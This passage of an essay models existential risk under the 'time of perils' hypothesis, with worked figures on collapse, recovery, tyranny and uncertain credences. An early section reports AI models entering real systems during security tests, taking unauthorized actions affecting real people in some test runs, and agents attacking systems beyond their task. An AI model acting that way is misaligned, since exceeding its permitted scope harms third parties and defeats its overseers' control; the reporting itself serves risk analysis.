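Current AI systems also provide evidence about whether developers could handle more dangerous ones. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They also questioned Anthropic's methodology.

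For the time of perils hypothesis, the reason current models pose little risk matters more than the finding that they do. Safety that comes from limited abilities disappears as models improve, so low risk from the models of 2026 is weak evidence about the risk from their successors.

The next review suggests that this protection may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check this judgement only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Publishing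 that evidence would let outsiders check the judgement more fully, but it might also speed up the race.

Several incidents show how control can fail in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models entered real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic didn't find one case from January until August because its first search had missed some of the records. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a different test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

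None of this came close to an existential catastrophe, and the testers had switched off the models' usual security safeguards. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the failures to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as to poor operational security. Better containment would address the poor security but would not by itself make the models trustworthy.

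Minor incidents may prompt people to add safeguards before a major one happens. Anthropic changed its practices, and the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Suppose harmless warnings are nine times as frequent as fatal accidents, and people fix the problem completely after the first warning. A fatal accident can then happen only if it comes before any warning, and the chance of that is 10 percent. But real fixes are rarely complete, and a model that could hide its faults might give no warning.

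In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei concludes that developers need more time. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it is helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed when a large group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked systems unrelated to their task. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

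Even a modest improvement in AI safety would justify delaying AI development, because other dangers would add so little risk during the delay, unless a more reckless developer took the lead as a result. Amodei gives that possibility as a reason against stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

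Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the concern about commercial racing but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz point to Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals and its decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow down. Amodei answers that Anthropic has also made costly choices for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting regulation. Even if he is right, one company's restraint can't limit its competitors. Admitting the evaluators was the only one of his three steps that Anthropic could take alone.

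### Whether the danger would be short

A decade of rapid invention, repeated alignment problems and shifts of power could be extremely dangerous and still fit the time of perils hypothesis. Ten transitions that each carry a 10 percent risk leave about a 35 percent chance of survival, whether they take ten years or a thousand. Faster transitions also leave people exposed to other dangers for less time. If those dangers add a risk of 7 percent per century until the last transition is over, the chance of survival stays at about 35 percent when the transitions take a decade, but falls to 17 percent when they take ten centuries.

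The advantage of moving quickly disappears if haste makes each transition riskier. Spreading the ten transitions over a century instead of a decade would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of each from 10 percent to below about 9.4 percent. That is a small improvement for ten times as much testing time, so the argument for a short perilous period does not imply that the shortest possible period is best.

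The risk that remains after the decade matters far more than the decade's length. Suppose the decade carries a total risk of 65 percent. Cutting that total by a tenth, to 58.5 percent, is worth 65*v* if each later century carries a risk of 0.1 percent. If survivors are left with hostile rivals, cheap weapons or institutions that no longer depend on them, and the risk is 5 percent per century, the same cut is worth 1.3*v*.

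## Including collapse, recovery and permanent bad outcomes

Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone largely assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. *High risk, low reward* retells it with nations falling and the survivors recovering over centuries. If recovery is uncertain, the first war also reduces the expected value of the future. Suppose the survivors have a 90 percent chance of recovering. Leaving aside the deaths themselves, the first war then destroys a tenth of that value, and killing the last 1 percent of people destroys the other nine-tenths. The second loss is nine times as large, which fits Parfit's view. At a 50 percent chance of recovery, the two losses are equal.

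### A model with four states

The models so far have treated every catastrophe as extinction. A less restrictive model has four states: civilization, collapse, extinction and a permanent bad outcome, such as a tyranny that never falls. In each century, civilization dies out with probability *e* or collapses with probability *c*. A collapsed society recovers with probability *p*, and otherwise loses its future. If we leave tyranny out for now and assume that recovery is quick and complete, the effective risk per century is

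*e* + *c*(1 − *p*).

This takes the place of *r* in the earlier formulas. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 percent per century, the risk of collapse is 10 percent, and neither ever changes:

| Chance of recovery | Effective risk per century | Value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth | Value of cutting this century's collapse risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.095*v* | 0.005*v* |
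| 90% | 3% | 0.067*v* | 0.033*v* |
| 80% | 4% | 0.05*v* | 0.05*v* |
| 50% | 7% | 0.029*v* | 0.071*v* |

If a civilization that collapses has probability *p* of recovering, removing one percentage point of collapse risk is worth 1 − *p* times as much as removing one point of extinction risk. The two risks matter equally when *c*(1 − *p*) equals *e*, where *c* is the probability of collapse and *e* is the probability of extinction. If recovery is 99 percent likely, collapse has to be a hundred times as likely as extinction to matter as much.

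The 2022 forecasting tournament gives some idea of the real ratio of collapse risk to extinction risk. The experts' median forecasts were 20 percent for a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity and 6 percent for extinction. If all the other 14 percentage points led to collapse, preventing collapse would matter as much as preventing extinction at a 57 percent chance of recovery. The superforecasters' forecasts of 9 and 1 percent put that break-even chance at 87.5 percent. Both break-even figures are too high, because many catastrophes of that size would not cause civilization to collapse.

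### Whether the survivors would die out

The most detailed work on this is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. Rodriguez thinks extinction within about a generation is exceedingly unlikely after a pandemic that kills half of humanity, and very unlikely after a war that kills 90 percent and causes a nuclear winter. Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely even if 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people, and puts the point where the chance passes 50 percent somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

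Stored food and other supplies would last the survivors between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. But fit and well-supplied explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably. For example, more than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did.

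Much of Rodriguez's confidence rests on the number of separate groups. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45 percent, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would be so fragile. These estimates assume independence, as similar estimates for space settlements do, and a lingering pathogen might reach every group.

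The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people who could keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) reports estimates from 150 to 40,000 and notes that some researchers reject any fixed minimum. Perhaps just 70 people founded the populations of the Americas and of Polynesia. Survivors must live close enough together to have children, so a thousand people in scattered bunkers may contribute little. A group barely large enough to be viable could also die out generations later because of a storm or a feud.

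### Whether they would rebuild

Past collapses are some evidence that civilization could recover from a global one. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summary of the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little to slow Europe's development. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, though the city of Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its own. These disasters were regional, however, so the rest of the world could supply goods, people and ideas. No known event has killed more than a fifth of humanity.

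If 99 percent of people died today, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. The video concludes that they would probably reindustrialize, though it could take centuries.

Rodriguez put the probability of regaining modern technology at between 97 and 99.99 percent, in a draft from 2019 and 2020 that was later published with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong. These figures are the chance that recovery comes before natural extinction. If recovery takes *T* years on average and natural extinction takes *L* years on average, that chance is *L*/(*L* + *T*). For a recovery that takes 30,000 years on average, it is 97 percent if *L* is 870,000 years, the bound from the survival of the genus *Homo*, but only about a third if *L* is 14,000 years, the most cautious bound.

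This method assumes that recovery stays possible for as long as people survive, so it can't rule out a permanent obstacle. If there is a 10 percent chance of such an obstacle, *p* can be at most 90 percent. Rodriguez has since come to think that lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

The recovery times are also uncertain. Farming began independently in several regions soon after the last ice age, but industry began only once. Rodriguez guesses that industry would take about 10,000 years to arise again from farming societies, then divides that by a number between 3 and 90 to account for the advantages survivors would have. Most of that speed-up comes from a factor of 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, recovery would be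 between half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time.

The case that knowledge would survive is stronger. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can't teach every practical skill, and small populations tend to lose skills over time. Builders forgot how to make concrete for many centuries, even though the Pantheon was still standing, but they had no manual to work from. Survivors of a modern collapse probably would have one.

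Fuel is harder to judge. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a supplement to *What We Owe the Future*, estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. It says it is hard to imagine people burning all of it, partly because that would require much better technology for extracting coal. Survivors with only hand tools would need coal near the surface. Some of this remains. Rodriguez notes that a single American surface mine produced twice as much coal in 2018 as all of Britain did in 1850, but A Happier World warns that easily accessible coal is disappearing fast.

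Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal. But in an essay cited by MacAskill (2022), Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, concludes that reindustrializing without fossil fuels would be difficult. Leaving accessible coal in the ground therefore raises *p* as well as limiting warming.

This evidence suggests that extinction soon after a collapse is unlikely unless nearly everyone dies, and that recovery is more likely than not. None of it supports a precise number, so whether *p* is 80 or 99 percent remains a matter of judgement. In the table, the value of preventing collapse differs about tenfold between those two figures.

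### Facing the same dangers again

A civilization that recovers will regain nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI, so it has to go through its own time of perils. Arepo (2025) argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that each attempt would be harder than the last, because earlier civilizations use up the easiest resources. Slower progress would then keep people in the dangerous period longer.

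In one of Arepo's scenarios, the dangerous period began in 1945, lasts 155 years and carries a 0.3 percent risk of collapse each year. Humanity has 75 years left in this period, so its chance of avoiding collapse and going on to settle other stars is 0.997^75, or 80 percent. If scarcity after a collapse makes the next civilization's dangerous period 1.4 times as long, that civilization's chance is 52 percent. If the period is four times as long, the chance is 16 percent.

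Suppose that people always recover, and that each further collapse lengthens the period by the same factor again. With a factor of 1.4, humanity's chance of eventual success is 97 percent today and would be 84 percent after a collapse, so a collapse would be about 13 percent as bad as extinction. With a factor of four, the chances are 83 and 16 percent, and a collapse would be about 81 percent as bad. A high chance of recovery is therefore not enough to make collapse a minor loss. In general, a collapse is as bad as this fraction of an extinction:

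1 − *p* × (value of the recovered future ÷ value of the present one).

Arepo admits that nobody can estimate the factor even to within an order of magnitude. Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested that later civilizations might develop as easily as ours did, since they could salvage refined metals from the ruins. Arepo replies that much of the metal would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years. If so, the speed of recovery matters a great deal, and Rodriguez's more optimistic range of 100 to 3,700 years allows for recovery either before or after that happens.

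Experience might also make the second attempt safer. People rebuilding after a nuclear war might be more careful with nuclear weapons, although if recovery took several thousand years, they might know of the war only as a legend.

Setbacks short of collapse could matter too. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes how an initial threat can weaken a system's ability to respond, as when organized crime intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police. The four-state model leaves this out, because *e* and *c* stay the same however badly the previous century went.

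### Better or worse values

A recovered civilization might also use its future differently. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse could lead to extinction or permanent stagnation but probably wouldn't. In a comment on A Happier World's video, Belfield adds that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate after a recovery.

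Suppose recovery is 90 percent likely and the recovered future is worth 80 percent as much as ours. By the formula above, a collapse is then 28 percent as bad as extinction, compared with 10 percent if values stay the same. If the recovered future is worth 20 percent more, the result is −8 percent, meaning that the collapse improves the long-run future on average. (The formula leaves out the billions of people the collapse would kill.)

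Rodriguez expects many values to survive, since religious norms and political institutions have often lasted for centuries or millennia while technologies came and went. But some values people now prize are recent. What We Owe the Future's *End Notes* cite a historian's estimate that well over three-quarters of people lived in some form of bondage, such as slavery or serfdom, at the end of the eighteenth century. The figure today is about 0.5 percent. Survivors who went back to farming by hand might bring back bondage, and industrializing again might not lead to abolition a second time.

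However, the recovered civilization should be compared with the present one, which could also go badly wrong, rather than with an ideal one. A collapse would matter less if the present civilization would probably go badly wrong without one.

### Permanent tyranny and other bad outcomes

Unlike extinction, a permanent tyranny would leave people alive, perhaps in great numbers, and it might last for millions of years if AI kept the regime's institutions in place. A lock-in could also happen without anyone intending harm. The same endnotes quote Ord's remark that "even reasonable normative views often recommend that they be locked in", because their supporters fear a worse view might win.

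To include a tyranny in the model, we need its value per century and its expected length. Suppose a good future has a risk of 0.1 percent per century and is worth 999*v* in total. A tyranny that lasts as long but is worth a tenth of *v* per century is worth about 100*v* in total, so preventing it gains about 0.9 times as much as preventing extinction. If each century of tyranny is as bad as a present century is good, the total is −999*v*, and preventing it gains twice as much as preventing extinction.

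How long a future lasts matters as much as how good or bad it is. A regime that controlled everyone might face a smaller risk of extinction than a free society. If its risk were 0.01 percent per century, it would last ten times as long on average, and a value of just −0.1*v* per century would add up to about −1,000*v*.

Whether the value is positive or negative depends on ethics as well as forecasts. Baum and colleagues note that people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and that suffering on factory farms could plausibly make the present world's total value negative. A permanent bad outcome might therefore seem much like ordinary life to the people in it.

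Lowering the risk of extinction makes a permanent bad outcome more likely, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to reach one. Suppose each dangerous century carries a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance of permanent tyranny and an 8 percent chance of lasting safety. If none of these happens, the danger continues into the next century. Humanity then has a 50 percent chance of ending in extinction, a 10 percent chance of ending in tyranny and a 40 percent chance of reaching safety. If people halve the extinction risk in every century, the chances become 33, 13 and 53 percent. Halving the risk is worthwhile unless the tyranny is more than four times as bad as the safe future is good.

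The balance is less favourable if the protective measures also help a tyrant, as worldwide surveillance might. If halving the extinction risk also raises the chance of tyranny from 2 to 3 percent per century, humanity's overall chance of ending in tyranny rises from 10 to 19 percent, and its chance of reaching safety from 40 to 50 percent. The measures then do more harm than good in expectation if the tyranny is more than about 1.1 times as bad as safety is good.

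### Whether these distinctions make reducing risk more important

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad predicts that including catastrophes other than extinction won't strengthen the case for reducing risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) gives a reason for modelling only extinction, which is that on many views the value that survives other catastrophes may be comparatively small.

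That reason depends on what we compare the collapse with. Suppose a collapse leaves 80 million people farming by hand forever, and their only extinction risk is the natural one of 1 in 870,000 a year. If their lives are as good as ours, each century is worth 0.01*v* and their future is worth about 87*v*. That is far less than the 999*v* of a safe modern civilization. But a modern civilization facing a constant risk of 20 percent per century can expect only 4*v*, less than a twentieth as much as the farmers, so permanent stagnation would be an improvement on the pessimist's assumptions.

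Thorstad's prediction about bad outcomes holds exactly in one case, where risk is the same every century and we cut every kind of catastrophe by the same proportion. Suppose each century carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, made up of 15 points of extinction and 5 points of a tyranny worth −1,000*v*. The future is then worth −246*v*. Cutting both risks by a tenth this century is still worth 0.1*v*, the same as if every catastrophe were extinction. Because the risk is constant, removing all of this century's risk only adds one safe century before the same future, which delays any tyranny without making it less likely.

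The result changes when people can choose which risk to cut. In the same example, cutting only the risk of tyranny by a tenth is worth 3.8*v*, while cutting only the risk of extinction by a tenth loses 3.7*v*. Work against tyranny can therefore be very valuable even if risk never falls, because a tyranny would last a long time, whereas constant danger otherwise rules out a long future.

The prediction also fails if there is a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each later century. If the whole 20 percent is extinction risk, cutting it by a tenth is worth 20*v*. If 5 of the 20 points are instead the risk of a tyranny worth −1,000*v*, cutting both risks by a tenth is worth 25*v*. If the tyranny is worth +100*v*, cutting both is worth 19.5*v*. Distinguishing the outcomes therefore makes reducing risk more valuable when some of them are worse than extinction,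 and slightly less valuable when the survivors keep part of the future's value.

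## Combining uncertain forecasts of future risk

Nobody knows which path risk will follow, so an estimate has to combine several by averaging the value of the future under each path, weighted by its probability. Averaging the levels of risk first and putting the result into the formula can greatly underestimate the value of the future. Suppose risk is equally likely to be 20 percent in every century or 0.01 percent in every century. The future is worth 4*v* in the first case and 9,999*v* in the second, so its expected value is about 5,000*v*, nearly all of it from the second case. The average risk is about 10 percent, and a constant risk of 10 percent would make the future worth only 9*v*.

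### Averaging paths instead of rates

The same thing happens with published estimates. Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, finds this intuitively much too low and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of survival is 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 percent. Averaging the rates instead would give only 0.4 percent.

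Survival is also evidence about which path humanity is on. If risk is either 20 or 0.01 percent per century, with equal odds at the start, the estimates change like this:

| Centuries survived | Chance that the higher risk is the true one | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 2% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The estimated risk falls by a factor of almost 300, although the true risk never changes. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, proves a more general version. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, with every value from zero to *K* equally likely. The chance of surviving to time *t* is then (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which soon becomes very close to 1/(*Kt*), and the estimated hazard rate falls like 1/*t*. If *K* is 0.223 per century, humanity has a 4.5 percent chance of lasting a hundred centuries. If the hazard rate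 were known to be the average, *K*/2, that chance would be about 1 in 70,000.

Ord's result holds only if the true hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate is certain to exceed some floor, the estimated hazard eventually settles at that floor. Ord also warns against relying on the average lifespan in such models. That average is infinite and depends entirely on durations far longer than any people have observed, and some unforeseen danger could make such durations impossible.

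### Safe worlds and dangerous worlds

The future can have a high expected value even when reducing risk has a low one. In the example with two equally likely constant risks, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.01 percent, so the expected value of the cut is also 0.1*v*. The expected value of the future is about 5,000*v*, but almost all of it comes from the case where the risk is 0.01 percent, and in that case there is almost no risk to remove.

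Now suppose this century's risk is known to be 20 percent and only the later risk is uncertain. The same cut is worth 0.1*v* if later centuries are equally dangerous and 200*v* if their risk is 0.01 percent, for an average of about 100*v*. The forecast for later centuries is the same as before, but the action is worth a thousand times as much. To estimate its value, we therefore need the probability that risk is high now and low later, which is the probability of a time of perils, and not just separate forecasts for the two periods.

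Measuring a cut in risk in percentage points can hide the fact that its value depends on the fraction of the risk removed. If the constant risk is 0.01 percent, removing 0.005 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* only because that is half of the risk.

### A one percent credence

Thorstad (2022) argues that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a hypothesis that is probably false can determine the expected value. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic would have to show that every high-stakes possibility is vanishingly unlikely.

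The two-stage formula shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000*v*. If this path has a 1 percent probability, it contributes 160*v* to the expected value. If the remaining 99 percent probability is assigned to a constant 20 percent risk, it contributes only 0.1*v*. The two contributions would be equal only if the probability of the favourable path fell to about 1 in 160,000.

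The contribution of 160*v* depends as much on the post-peril risk of one in a million per century as on the 1 percent credence. If the post-peril risk is instead 0.1 percent, the cut in risk is worth 16*v*, and a 1 percent credence contributes just 0.16*v*. One in a million is also a hundred times lower than the tighter bound on natural risk. Very safe futures are worth so much that they dominate the average unless their probability falls at least as fast as their value rises.

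Rendall thinks it is reasonable to have a credence of 5 or 10 percent that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, and that 0.5 percent would be too low. Rendall calls this a subjective judgement. One reason for it is that safety could come in several ways, including through a friendly AI with a permanent advantage, space settlement or something unforeseen.

A commenter on Chappell's post objected that people can seem overconfident whether they dismiss the time of perils or take it seriously. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance must also think that risk in the distant future might be almost zero. If risk is 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and halves every century after that, it is about 1 in 10^18 by the 100th, which seems absurdly precise. The commenter later withdrew the objection because the future has infinite expected value even if risk falls only as 1/*N*, where *N*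 is the number of the century.

The commenter may have given up too quickly. Suppose each century has value *v*, and the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 the next, 1/7 the one after, and so on. The total expected value is infinite, but it accumulates so slowly that it reaches only 58*v* over a billion years. Over that period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.5*v*, so a gentle decline in risk is not enough for astronomical value if value per century is constant. If value grows linearly with time, the same cut is worth about a million *v*.

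### Earning the credence

Thorstad (2025) replies to Chappell in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that we shouldn't give a possibility a 1 percent probability just because someone has named it. Thorstad compares the argument to Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. The standard objection is that another possible god might punish believers. One could likewise imagine a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, but Thorstad would give that less than one chance in 10^100.

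The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that imply a huge expected value for reducing existential risk make several strong claims at once. Risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10^−15.

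Despite this objection, Chappell is right that calling the hypothesis "inconclusive" or "probably false" doesn't make its expected contribution small. But Thorstad is also right that the credence needs support. Otherwise, as in Pascal's Wager, people can choose a probability first and then imagine a payoff large enough to outweigh it, however low it is.

The carols are a poor comparison, though, because most people want humanity to survive and would work to make it safer, while nobody is trying to bring about endless carols. A credence well above 1 percent in some large fall in risk within a few centuries seems reasonable. Even 1 percent is much harder to justify for a risk that stays at one in a million for hundreds of thousands of centuries, since the evidence from treaties, growth and AI has almost no bearing on such long periods.

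The average should also include long bad futures. Suppose a bad future would last as long as the good one, have equal but negative value, and be half as likely as the good one to follow survival. Including it would cancel half of the 160*v*. Chappell allows for this but thinks such futures are much less credible than the time of perils.

Some people doubt that they can assign any precise probability. Commenting on Chappell's post, Anthony DiGiovanni questions whether this kind of averaging works for people with imprecise expectations. Someone whose credence ranges from one in a billion to 1 percent gets a contribution anywhere between 0.000016*v* and 160*v*, and can't tell from the arithmetic which end to use.

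### Eighteen premises

*Charting the precipice*, David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, offers one way to estimate how likely the hypothesis is. It lists 18 premises for a strong, AI-based version. Some of them require aligned AI, once it exists, to remove the other existential risks, stop misaligned rivals, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall into the wrong hands.

Bernard shows how quickly the joint probability falls if all 18 premises are necessary, equally likely and independent. Multiplying it by the 16,000*v* from the favourable path gives:

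| Probability of each premise | Probability of all 18 | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 2,400*v* |
| 75% | 0.56% | 90*v* |
| 50% | 0.00038% | 0.06*v* |
| 25% | 1 in 69 billion | practically 0 |

(The report's own figure for 25 percent is a hundred times too high.)

Bernard presents these numbers as an illustration and warns about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split a claim into many steps, give each a moderate probability and multiply, without noticing that the steps tend to be true together. For example, an AI able to remove the other existential risks would probably also be able to stop a misaligned rival. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance of being true, but the second is 90 percent likely when the first is true, the probability of both is 45 percent, rather than the 25 percent it would be if the steps were independent.

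The premises also matter to very different degrees. In the case worth 16,000*v*, the failure of a single premise could have these effects:

| What goes differently | Change in the calculation | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI is not a danger | Risk in the two perilous centuries is 7% instead of 20% | 6,500*v* |
| Future lives count for 1% as much as present ones | Every later century is worth 0.01*v* | 160*v* |
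| AI stays aligned for only 1,000 centuries | Humanity then dies out | 16*v* |
| Aligned AI can't remove the other dangers | Risk stays at 7% in every later century | 0.25*v* |
| Animals or digital minds suffer greatly | Every safe century is worth −0.1*v* | −1,600*v* |

The conclusion therefore depends much less on how dangerous AI is than on whether safety lasts and whether the future is good. It also depends on how future lives are discounted. Giving them all a fixed weight of 1 percent leaves 160*v*, while discounting them by 1 percent a year leaves only about 0.02*v* because the discount compounds.

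Rethink Priorities concludes that a low credence in the version with all 18 premises is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on that version alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1 percent. That seems fair, though the hypothesis as a whole could be more probable.

### Whether preventing extinction makes a long future more likely

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that the future may be astronomically valuable but doubts that reducing near-term extinction risk can be astronomically cost-effective. Preventing extinction makes worlds with almost no value less likely, but it may not make the best worlds much more likely. The probability could move to worlds that are only slightly better, such as one where the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

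The critic compares this to a pen that has gone missing from a desk after ten minutes. Light could have travelled 180 million kilometres in that time, but the pen is far more likely to be in the house. Likewise, the critic expects an action to shift probability mainly to nearby outcomes, and points out that the measurable effects of health programmes seem to fade within decades or centuries.

Another forum user replied that the chance of reaching the distant future is the product of the chances of surviving each period along the way. If an action raises the first factor from 0.80 to 0.82, the whole product rises by 2.5 percent unless later factors fall. The chance of a long future would stay the same only if survivors faced extra danger that exactly cancelled the improvement, and there is usually no reason to expect that. For example, a young castaway who survives a dangerous week at sea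 can expect to live for decades.

This reply works only if the action removes a danger rather than postponing it. Suppose a temporary ban lowers this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent by delaying a reckless AI project, and the project goes ahead just as recklessly in the next century. If humanity's chance of surviving both centuries stays at 64 percent, the ban adds only 0.02*v*, compared with 16,000*v* for a cut that removes the danger. Actions against transition risks may well only postpone them, unless people use the delay to make the transition safer.

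The same forum user suggested a better form of the objection. Anyone who expects an astronomically long future must think that risk is tiny in most centuries. If the present century is like the others, there is hardly any risk to remove. The time of perils hypothesis avoids this problem by treating the present as an exception, so the objection is a challenge to show that high risk now and low risk later occur together.

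### Uncertain persistence and tiny probabilities

Tarsney applies similar reasoning when comparing research on existential risk with public health programmes. The most important unknown is the rate of events that would erase the research's effect on the distant future. Tarsney sets minimum credences for favourable possibilities and thinks anything lower would be overconfident. This avoids guessing a full probability distribution for the rate, which would make the answer depend heavily on the extremes.

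Tarsney gives large-scale space settlement at least a 1 in 1,000 chance if humanity survives the next thousand years, and then gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to an erasure rate of no more than one in a million a year. Even if humanity stays in the solar system and the rate is 0.1 percent a year in all other cases, the research does at least 47 times as much good as the health programmes. Adding a one in a million chance of vast digital populations raises this to about 158 billion times. Almost all of the increase comes from the case where all three possibilities hold, which has a probability of one in a trillion.

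One reviewer suggested that the chance of such digital populations might be as small as 10^−1000. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits that these judgements are partly subjective. The calculation also assumes that the research improves humanity's odds over the next thousand years by the same amount, whatever the level of risk afterwards. If civilizations that are stable later also tend to be safe now, the research has less risk to reduce in the worlds that contribute most to the result.

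Many people distrust expected value when tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine which option it favors. Philosophers call the willingness to follow it in such cases fanaticism. One alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

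Cutting this century's risk by a tenth passes all of these tests, because with a 1 percent credence in the favourable path, the cut has about a 1 in 6,250 chance of securing the long future. Smaller actions may not pass. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Multiplying by the 1 percent credence gives about 1 in 10 million, which Condorcet and Borel would ignore but Monton would not. In Tarsney's example, spending a million dollars changes the probability of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. Multiplying that by the same credence gives a probability below even Monton's threshold.

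The expected value shrinks further when the case relies on several small credences. If it needs three independent claims, each with a 1 percent probability, the expected value falls by a factor of a million, from 16,000*v* to 0.016*v*. Thorstad therefore argues that defenders can't keep answering each new doubt by saying that a small probability is enough.

A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one action. A thousand donors who each give a million dollars would all ignore the long future under Monton's threshold, although their combined effect is well above it. Greaves and MacAskill prefer to judge the probability for society as a whole, which avoids this problem.

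The result also depends on whether people ignore unlikely effects or unlikely futures. In the case with a 1 percent credence, the long safe future has a 0.64 percent chance, far above any of these thresholds. Someone who ignores only very unlikely futures would therefore still count even a tiny increase in its probability at full value.

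## Checking cost-effectiveness estimates

Donors and governments usually see the result of these choices as a single figure, such as a cost per life saved. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad examines several such figures and finds the same three problems in them. One figure, for protection against engineered diseases, is simple enough to recalculate in full.

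### Three errors

In 2013 Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a population of one billion for another billion years, which would add up to 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

That multiplication works only if the risk is the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. Thorstad calls this chance cumulative risk, and it equals 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. If this century's risk is 20 percent, the apparently tiny cut therefore requires risk to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay there for ten million centuries.

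The second error is to ignore background risk, which comes from all the dangers an action leaves in place. Even if the action prevents one existential catastrophe, one of those dangers may soon cause another.

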